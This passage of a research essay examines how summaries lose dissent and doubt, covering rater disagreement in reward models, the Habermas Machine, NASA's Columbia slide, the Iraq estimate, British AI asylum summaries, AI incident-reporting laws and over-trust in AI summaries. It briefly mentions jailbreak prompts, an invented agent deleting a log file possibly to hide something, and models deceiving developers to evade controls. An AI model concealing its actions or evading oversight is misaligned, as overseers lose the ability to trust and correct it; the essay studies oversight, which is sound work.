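Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested this on a public set of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the program which was which. The spread of the scores revealed the conflict. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving. Judging each answer by the low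 end of its range cut that to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. These were ratings of AI answers, so this is fairly direct evidence that keeping a record of disagreement can help catch unsafe behavior.

Several later projects also treat disagreement among raters as information. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank AI answers and write down what a good answer should do or avoid. The company describes the result as a tool for understanding disagreement rather than a list of correct answers, though its staff cleaned and combined the criteria before releasing them. In 2025, OpenAI also compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Some disagreements led to proposed changes, which the company adopted, postponed or set aside. OpenAI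 still decided which objections counted, but in a separate step that people can ask about.

### A system that listened to the minority

The best-known evidence that a model can preserve dissent comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups whose members disagree about politics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five.

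Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses these predictions to choose which statements the group sees. The members rank those statements and write critiques of the winner. The system then produces revised statements for another vote.

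To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The first statements had a minority weight of 0.29, meaning that they lay 29 percent of the way from the majority's position to the minority's. This matched the minority's average share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, they ranked revisions that used the critiques above revisions the system made without them.

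This is good evidence against the idea that language models always flatten disagreement, particularly since the system used a model that is now very old. But the measure has a weakness, because a statement like "There are good arguments on both sides" would land near the middle of the line without containing any of the minority's arguments. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority view. People's opinions also moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

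The system also had a different goal from an oversight summary. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the system's designers built it to produce agreement and then treated agreement as success. All ten log-file reviewers would endorse the statement "The agent deleted a log file during maintenance," but it leaves out what they disagreed about, which an overseer needs to know.

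Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, criticize the voting rule because it can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. They also note that the minority's influence in the 2024 results is only an average across many groups. In their example, a system drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slim majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. They propose a rule that guarantees groups of every size some power to block a statement.

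The machine's developers agree that the rule is a choice. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that it could be changed to amplify minority voices. Work on an earlier version compared rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied person.

The chance to read the statement and object probably helped the minority most. People who give feedback on AI systems rarely get that chance. A user who rated a chatbot's answer last month never sees the summary of the ratings. In the log-file case, nobody sent the line to the tenth reviewer, who could have spotted the missing comment in seconds.

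Even when dissent reaches the reader, it may have little effect. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, an AI system passed on the junior member's views anonymously. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. The experiment had only 24 groups, and they held live discussions rather than reading summaries. But the result suggests that "one reviewer suspected concealment" may influence readers more than "concealment is possible", which they could mistake for the model's own routine caution.

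### Edits that lean in one direction

A model can also weaken dissent by changing the opinions it passes on. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models rewrite people's posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They instructed the models to preserve the original voice and meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after rewriting. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved social media posts, it shifted them toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly showed similar patterns, though for some topics the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

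The researchers also tested a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok explains a post to readers. They collected 1,170 of its statements about 78 posts on abortion. When the post was pro-choice, 35 percent of the statements supported it and 10 percent opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4 percent opposed it. One of the four guidelines in X's published instructions caused this difference by telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the researchers found no significant lean either way. A summarizer's instructions can also tilt its output, as the JANUS experiment showed, and the person who wrote them may not have intended that.

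These shifts are measurements, although classifiers or another model scored the texts. The paper's larger claim, that such edits can move the opinion of a whole population, comes from a mathematical model. In it, each person repeatedly updates their opinion:

> new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of their contacts' AI-edited opinions

Here λ is how stubborn the person is. If everyone is equally stubborn, influence between people is balanced and each edit keeps a share *m* of the original opinion while pulling the rest toward the AI's own position, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single edit multiplied by

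> (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. The bias grows because people absorb edited opinions and then express new ones, which the AI edits again. In simulations based on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the single-edit bias. Neither result measures opinion change in real people, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say a large study with real users is still needed.

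The multiplier probably doesn't apply to ten reviewers who work separately, because they never read one another's edited opinions. It could apply if a company showed its reviewers AI-written summaries of past cases before they judged new ones. The measured bias matters more for ordinary feedback, since it appeared even though the models had instructions to preserve the meaning. However, those models were rewriting single posts, which is a different task from summarizing hundreds.

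### When it is right to leave dissent out

Some dissent is a mistake, such as when a rater clicks the wrong button or misreads the question. If a summary reported every such mistake, overseers would soon skip the part about dissent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers by their average value if the hidden influences on people's ratings act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Averaging therefore works well when people disagree because of careless clicks, but it can go wrong when the disagreement has a systematic cause, such as the income of the students who needed to hear about the grant.

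When only one person dissents, counting can't separate the two, but that person's reason sometimes can. The tenth reviewer pointed to a specific record in the deleted file, which anyone with the transcript can check. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a similar loss among AI agents discussing a medical study. They had to decide whether an ultrasound scan makes it easier to insert a tube into a neck vein. In their first opinions, the agents raised the main problem, that most patients in the study had no benefit. A later review repeated the group's conclusion without addressing that problem, and the agents unanimously answered "yes" when the correct answer was "maybe".

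Whether the overseer would have wanted to see an objection is a better test than how many people raised it. Suppose a lone suspicion that an agent is hiding something is right 2 times in 100 and takes five minutes to check. Checking 100 of them takes a little over eight hours and finds two agents that were hiding something. Most safety teams would gladly spend a day on that, but not on 100 lone complaints that an answer was too long, even if more of those complaints were justified.

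The summarizer can't apply this test unless someone has explained what the overseer cares about, and nobody can list every important kind of objection in advance. A company could learn more by sampling the dissent its summaries left out and asking overseers which items they would have wanted to see. It should ask before anyone has investigated the items, because an objection may be worth five minutes of an overseer's time even if it turns out to be wrong.

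## What is lost when incident reports and case files are summarized?

A summary of 1,000 users' comments gives an overseer a general picture. An incident report or case file concerns one event or person, and somebody usually has to make a decision based on it, so leaving one sentence out of its summary can change the outcome. Organizations were leaving out such sentences long before language models existed. Two official American inquiries, one into a space shuttle accident and one into intelligence about Iraq, traced these omissions in enough detail to provide a baseline for judging AI summaries. The best-documented AI case is a British tool that summarizes asylum interviews. All three cases come from outside AI oversight, and comparable inquiries within it are hard to find.

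### The last line of a slide

On January 16, 2003, during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors spent several days estimating the damage. On February 1, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through a hole. The shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died.

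The engineers had no pictures of the damaged area. They relied partly on Crater, a computer model that predicts how deeply debris will cut into a shuttle's heat-protection tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report reproduced a slide about this work by the contractor Boeing, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title meant that the model tended to predict deeper damage than tests had produced. The reason to distrust that reassurance was in the slide's last line, which used the word "significantly" for the difference in size between the test pieces and the foam. The test pieces were about 3 cubic inches, while the engineers estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as much.

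At that point the doubt was still in writing, though at the bottom of a slide with a comforting title. It disappeared at the next step, when the engineers briefed a manager, who then briefed the team in charge of the flight. According to the board, engineers at the first briefing believed that management focused on the conclusion that the foam posed no danger to the flight, rather than on the large uncertainties behind it. By the time The Washington Times (2003) printed the conclusion, taken from NBC, it was that there might be local damage but "no burn-through and no safety of flight issue". That wording gives a reader no reason to ask about the size of the test pieces, which makes it an example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption.

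Managers also had a reason to find the conclusion believable, because shuttles had survived earlier debris strikes. Debris hit Columbia on its first flight in 1981, when NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, and the board described continued foam strikes after that. NASA took no pictures of the wing during the 2003 flight. Its engineers and managers made three separate requests for them, and the board counted at least eight more missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now.

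The slide was only part of the problem. The engineers themselves had concluded, with reservations, that the shuttle could return safely, and a better slide would still have included that conclusion, though it might have persuaded someone to approve the pictures.

### One estimate in two versions

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Within days the CIA released a 28-page public white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in a 2004 report. Some of the differences are short enough to show in a table.

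| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs | "Iraq has continued" its weapons programs |
| An estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons, after the warning that "we have little specific information" | An estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons, without the warning |
| The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for a nuclear program | "Some" specialists doubted it |

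The words "we judge" were the only sign that this sentence was an opinion, though an editor could remove them simply to shorten it. The third change kept the dissent but left out who held it, which was the best reason to take it seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that the white paper also contained threatening language that wasn't in the estimate. The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which had no access to the more careful version.

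Doubt had also been lost earlier, in the classified estimate. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) describes the committee's finding that major judgments in the estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or weren't supported by it. The estimate contained many caveats, but the agencies hadn't adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers. Copying every caveat from the estimate into the white paper would therefore have restored only the doubt lost between the two documents.

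A careful reader could have found the doubt on the Columbia slide, but would have needed the original document to know that the white paper had left out a warning about chemical weapons. People can evidently lose doubts in either direction, since the slide erred toward reassurance about the shuttle and the white paper toward alarm about Iraq.

### Asylum interviews in Britain

Asylum seekers in Britain describe what they fled in an interview with the Home Office, the interior ministry, whose caseworkers decide whether they can stay. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation now condenses it for the caseworker. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group based on a six-month investigation using parliamentary questions and records requests.

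The government had practical reasons to want the tool. Around 100,000 cases were waiting when the pilots began in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Delay also harms claimants, who can't plan their lives until they have an answer. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that the ministry wanted to improve productivity and keep order in the asylum system. In a later answer, *Asylum* (2026), Norris announced that the tool had come into use on April 27, 2026. He stressed that it can't decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

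The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilot phases. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32 percent) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Reviewers who spot-checked the decisions found similar quality in both groups, and none of the interviewed caseworkers thought the summaries had influenced a decision.

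These results have a serious limit. Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 percent that they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The ministry then handled those cases in the usual way. The comparison therefore covers only summaries that a specialist had already approved. It doesn't show how caseworkers would have done with the rejected ones, which they would see in normal use because nobody screens the summaries first.

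The pilot's critics have also left out a detail. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that 23 percent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries, but it omits that the survey drew 26 responses, so the figure represents about six people. The paper is a briefing for members of Parliament, about a page long, and the number of respondents is the kind of detail human writers leave out to save space.

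### What counted as a failure

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 failed the second review. If only the second review counts, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15 percent.

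A summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the facts. The marking form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

In a hypothetical case, a claimant says that the police threatened her twice and, on page 31, that they have since arrested her brother. A summary that accurately reports both threats but omits the arrest contains no factual error. A specialist might still call it useful for getting to know the case, and it would then pass, even though the arrest might be the strongest evidence that she is in danger now. The 22 percent may therefore leave out many of the summaries that matter most here.

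Open Rights Group contrasts both failure rates with the pilot's 9 percent, but the standards differed. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary because information was missing. After the rollout, missing information counted only if it also made the summary useless or inconsistent. The newer standard seems more lenient on this point, which makes the higher rate more worrying, but the specialists may have been stricter in other ways. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* notes that Open Rights Group found the exact procedure unclear.

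It is also unclear how the specialists picked the 203 summaries. If they picked them at random, the true failure rate at the first review is probably between 17 and 28 percent. If they chose cases that looked difficult, the rate for ordinary cases could be much lower. Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3 percent, but it based that figure on an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, and a case that staff handle doesn't necessarily involve a new summary.

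Specialists found 45 failures in a sample of 203. A sample that size can reveal a problem, but it doesn't help the claimants outside it. For them, someone has to notice the mistake while working on the case. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, but according to Illingworth they sent seven reports in four months, so they either miss most bad summaries or don't report them.

### Did the summaries change any decisions?

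Nobody outside the Home Office can tell how the tool has affected asylum decisions, and perhaps nobody inside it can either. The published pilot found no difference in decision quality, but only for approved summaries. Figures for the whole asylum system don't settle the question. Electronic Immigration Network reports Open Rights Group's finding that initial decisions per month fell by about 42 percent from the same period a year earlier, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 percent. These figures don't support the idea that the tool has sped up the system, but staffing, policy and the mix of cases all affect them. Bot Mutiny also mentions a sharp rise in appeals, which could have many causes.

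The ministry could learn a lot by finding the cases behind the 45 failed summaries and having caseworkers who haven't seen the summaries decide those cases again from the transcripts. It has promised to publish updated evaluations.

Illingworth argues that the 23-minute saving counts against the government's assurances, because the pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, and that time falls only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the case. A reader who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that helped them find their bearings. But skimming could also explain why the time fell by a third, and the pilot didn't record which pages people read.

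The summaries in the pilot had no references to the transcript, which made it hard for caseworkers to check a particular sentence. The designers left references out to keep the tool simple, but some caseworkers said that not having them reduced the time they saved. Alsherif and Deen add that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with Norris's statement that they must read all the evidence, because someone can read both documents without comparing them. They may also read the transcript with the summary's version of the story already in mind.

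The claimant would be the best person to spot an omission. Claimants can correct the transcript of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. A right to correct the summary would be an obvious safeguard, and a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned concluded that denying people that chance may break data protection law. The Home Office says the tool only helps caseworkers find their way around the records.

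### A tool that cites its sources

Another British agency has avoided some of these faults. The Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, often after an employer has reported a concern. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the agency's new tool, which summarizes the evidence in each report and gives a citation for every point. The agency has also listed the tool on the government's public register of algorithms, which doesn't include the Home Office's asylum tools.

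About 16 caseworkers use the tool for some 1,200 cases a month, or roughly 75 each. The agency lists omissions and over-reliance as risks and requires caseworkers to review the source material. It also runs automatic checks of whether the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved. If the tool never retrieved page 12, these checks won't catch its omission from the summary. The citations won't reveal it either, because they lead only to pages the tool used. The agency tested the tool on 15 training cases and about 140 real ones but has published no accuracy figure. The missing figure matters because a reassuring summary can end a case at the first look, as in the invented log-file case.

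### Who receives the full report of an AI incident

Laws now require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and in California the report is itself a summary. The state's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents are deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

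The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The company writes that statement, and the law doesn't require it to attach the transcript or the log, so officials start with a text in which the developer has already decided what mattered. Under the law's definition, a deception qualifies only if it "materially" raised the risk, and someone at the company has to judge that before filing a report.

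The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some that companies use in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Its "serious incidents" include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Companies generally have 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system, and less time for deaths and damage to infrastructure. They may send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

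| Law | Who receives the company's report | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with lawmakers, the governor and other agencies | An annual report with anonymized, aggregated information |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The national authority where the incident happened, which notifies the European Commission | No required public report on each incident |
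| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No required public report on each incident |

California's first annual report is due in 2027. SB 53 exempts the incident reports themselves from public records requests, so most people will see only the aggregate report. Confidentiality could keep a detailed account of a model's theft from helping someone steal another, and companies may write more frankly if competitors can't read their reports. But few companies build such models. If only two incidents occur in a year, an official who wants to hide which companies were involved may have to leave out the details that explain what happened. Readers told only of "two incidents involving deceptive behavior" couldn't tell whether the incidents were harmless or nearly caused serious harm.

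### Language models that read incident reports

There is little public evidence on whether the officials who receive these AI incident reports use language models to summarize them. Other regulators have started using language models this way. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration introduced Elsa, a language model tool for its staff. Its listed uses include summarizing adverse events, which are harmful reactions that patients may have had to a drug. The announcement gave no figures on what the summaries leave out.

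Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where analysts add a short synopsis to each. Tikayat Ray and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write synopses of such reports and used software to measure how close they were in meaning to the analysts' versions. They also asked it which human factors, such as fatigue or distraction, had contributed. Analysts had also named 61 percent of the factors ChatGPT named. The model is now very old, and similarity is a weak test for safety work because two synopses can have almost identical wording even when only one mentions that the pilot wasn't sure which runway it was.

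The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort cases from the public AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. A reader who doubts a label can look up the underlying news reports. The public won't be able to do this when California publishes totals from confidential reports, whether people or machines sort the reports.

US agencies must consider public comments on proposed regulations and respond to the significant ones, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). AI tools can group thousands of identical form letters, which saves work and loses almost nothing. But comments aren't votes, and an engineer who shows that a proposed limit is physically impossible to meet may deserve a longer answer than 50,000 people who dislike it. A summary that orders points by popularity would put the engineer's point last.

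### What machines add

Most of the problems with the asylum summaries had already occurred in summaries written by people. Managers at NASA received a conclusion without its limits, and readers of the white paper couldn't see the original. The Home Office's caseworkers were also under pressure before the tool was introduced. In *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, the official borders inspector (ICIBI) had already criticized the ministry for letting quality checks suffer for the sake of productivity, and called the quality of its data "inexcusably awful". It would be unfair to compare the tool with a caseworker who has unlimited time.

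The Boeing slide affected one flight, but the Home Office gave its AI tool to every asylum caseworker, so a weakness in the prompt or the model can cause the same omission in thousands of files. If the model tends to drop threats that a claimant mentions only once, for example, every claimant whose case depends on such a threat is at the same disadvantage. It is unknown whether GPT-4o does this, because nobody has published a breakdown of the 45 failures by type.

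When an AI writes the summary, it is also harder to find someone who can explain an omission. The Columbia board could ask engineers what they had meant, and the Senate committee could ask officials why the caveats were missing. A caseworker who asks a language model why it left out an arrest will get a plausible answer, but it may not be the real cause. The people who wrote the tool's prompt could at least explain their instructions, but the Home Office has refused to publish them.

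An AI summary is easier to test than a NASA manager's understanding of a briefing, because anyone with the prompt and the model can repeat it many times. Illingworth wrote his own version of the secret prompt, sat the interview himself and ran the tool a hundred times to see how the result changed. The Home Office could do this properly, using the real prompt and transcripts in which specialists have marked the essential facts, and count how often each fact appears in the summaries. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January, so the Home Office may soon have to choose a new model. The results for the 203 summaries won't apply to that model.

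## Do readers trust an AI-written summary more than they should?

A bad summary does little damage if the reader distrusts it and checks the source record. Home Office caseworkers reported only seven bad asylum summaries in four months, but that figure doesn't show whether they trusted the tool too much or fixed its mistakes without reporting them. Finding out would require measuring separately whether a summary changes what readers think, whether they consider it impartial, and whether they check it, because a summary can sway readers who say they distrust it, and readers who consider it fair may still read the whole source record. Most of the evidence comes from shoppers, search users, doctors and scientists, with a few studies of people who check AI systems.

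### Influence on what readers think

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on influence. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance, then showed 2,004 American adults a made-up page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told GPT-4o to cover only the benefits or only the harms, and to use nothing but the twelve results, so each summary repeated some of the information on the page and added none.

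The table shows how far each group differed from the people who saw no summary, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it | +0.09 (may be chance) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies in its favor | +0.04 (may be chance) | −0.23 |

These effects are small. If we picked at random one person who had read the summary of benefits and one who had seen no summary, the first would have the more favorable attitude about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the summary had no effect. A shift of that size matters mostly in close cases.

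Placing the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI. Knowing the topic did not clearly reduce the influence of summaries of harms. GPT-4o was instructed to write one-sided summaries, so the experiment does not measure the effect of ordinary ones.

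Participants also couldn't click on the results, so Xu and colleagues couldn't tell whether reading the originals would have undone the effect. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that. In a preregistered experiment, 278 people imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on five-point scales after reading its description, then read an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews, rating the product again after each. Some people always saw the summary first, and others always saw the reviews first. The researchers had edited Amazon's real AI summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version.

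According to the researchers' statistical model, a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction when they read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when they read it afterward. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People revised their impression of the summary's product after reading the reviews, but a summary rarely changed an impression formed from reviews. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Negative summaries also moved people more than positive ones, possibly because ratings based on a seller's description started high and had little room to rise.

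This is fairly reassuring about readers who go on to read the originals. But the researchers showed everyone four short reviews, whereas an overseer who reads "benign error" has to decide whether to open the transcript, and will base that decision partly on the summary.

People also seemed unaware of some of the summary's influence. At the end, they ranked the sources by helpfulness. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and a source can change someone's opinion without seeming helpful, so the figure probably overstates how often people misjudged themselves. The result is still a reason to doubt overseers who say they don't really rely on the summary.

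Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment on social media discussions. In it, AI summaries made polarized threads look balanced, and readers conformed more to the majority when they were shown the percentage of commenters who agreed. In the invented log-file case, a reader who is told that eight of ten reviewers called the deletion an error may therefore be more likely to agree with the eight.

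### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are impartial. Numbers gained some of their authority in a similar way, because they seemed not to depend on anyone's personal judgment.

Whether people act on this assumption depends on the task. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reviews two findings that seem to contradict each other. Logg and colleagues (2019) reported algorithm appreciation, in which people preferred an algorithm's predictions to other people's on tasks with an objective answer. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) reported algorithm aversion, in which people avoided an algorithm's advice, particularly after seeing it make mistakes, even though the advice was better on average than human advice. Later research found stronger aversion on tasks that call for subjective or moral judgment.

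A summary of an AI system's behavior mixes factual reporting with judgment. Whether the agent deleted a log file is a question of fact, but deciding whether it meant to hide something takes judgment, and readers might well prefer a human opinion on that. A sentence like "reviewers judged the deletion a benign error" combines the two, so readers who trust a machine to report facts may trust the verdict too. This is a guess, because these studies didn't test sentences that mix fact and judgment.

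People's aversion to AI advice on moral questions also seems fairly easy to overcome. Venerina and colleagues gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some answered in a group with six actors posing as participants, four of whom spoke before them. Others first heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI system. Most of the answers given by the actors and the voice went against what people normally choose. When the voice gave only an answer, people conformed much less than they did with the human group. When it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, they conformed nearly as much. The "AI" was a set of recordings and the dilemmas were hypothetical, but a summary that gives a plausible reason for its verdict may also persuade readers more than one that gives only the verdict.

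People can also mistake a biased AI for an impartial one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted it more. Some called it "objective" and "fair". People who talked to the disapproving version mentioned objectivity about as often.

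Both versions were instructed to take a side, so neither was objective. Apparently, whether people see a model as objective doesn't depend much on whether it is. These conversations were about personal quarrels, so people had a stake in the answer. An overseer usually has less at stake in one log file, but a safety team that hopes its new model is ready for release may be closer to their position.

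The shoppers distrusted the summaries but were still influenced by them. Some wrote comments such as "I listen to people over AI", and as a group they ranked the summaries well below the reviews. A warning label that tells readers to be skeptical may therefore do little, because many already are.

### How often people check

At AI companies, how much people check depends on capacity as well as trust. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Even staff who didn't trust the monitors couldn't read many more.

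Most of the evidence about professionals is self-reported. Studies that log how often they open the source behind a summary are hard to find in medicine, law, peer review or content moderation. There is some behavioral evidence about the general public. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared.

In a survey of healthcare professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, those who used AI to draft documents such as discharge summaries said they checked an average of 70 percent of them line by line. Respondents who trusted the tools more checked less completely. Yet 64 percent had come across a clinically relevant error, so many knew that the documents they didn't fully check could contain one. The true rate may be lower, since doctors are often reluctant to admit signing something they haven't read.

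Family doctors in another study, *Ambient scribe in general practice*, showed little sign of trusting AI summaries too much. They used a tool that listens to a consultation and summarizes it, and most said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary. One kept making personal notes because he couldn't rely on the system. Unlike people who oversee AI, these doctors had been in the room and could compare the summary with their own memory.

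A reader who wasn't there has to rely on training or experience to notice an omission. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the patient's new drugs but gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers, and didn't make clear whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician noticed because anyone with that training would expect an explanation. Similarly, an experienced AI overseer might ask what was in the deleted log file, while a new one might not.

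### Scientists who used models to review papers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare randomized experiment with expert readers, run with the organizers of ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned them from using language models. The other let them use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers randomly moved a tenth to the ban.

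The ban on models made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. A second comparison, between reviewers of the same papers, gave the same result. Reviews were about 7 percent longer when the policy allowed models.

This is good evidence that giving experts a language model doesn't shift their judgments in one direction, but the trial didn't test summaries. It compared policies, and in a survey afterward 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, compared with 91.5 percent under the other policy. Both groups also had instructions to read the main text of every paper. The average could stay the same even if the model made some reviewers too generous and others too harsh, and nobody knows which papers deserved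 acceptance.

In the survey, 84 percent of reviewers who had used a model said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. Kim and colleagues stress that they didn't observe this directly. Such answers may be unreliable. Although 57 percent of users also said the model had made them more confident in their evaluations, the confidence ratings reviewers submitted with their reviews were nearly the same under both policies.

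Many reviewers worried about being influenced by a model. Among those who hadn't used one and explained why, 22 percent mentioned independent judgment, ownership or responsibility, and about as many doubted that models could do the job. One reviewer who had used a model admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

Area chairs, who read all the reviews of a paper and recommend a decision, do work closer to an AI overseer's. Of the 72 who described how they had used a model, 46 percent had asked it to synthesize the reviewers' views, which is much like condensing ten opinions about a log file. But the experiment randomized only the reviewers' policy, so it can't show whether a synthesis ever led an area chair to overlook the one reviewer who had found a serious flaw.

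### People who check AI systems

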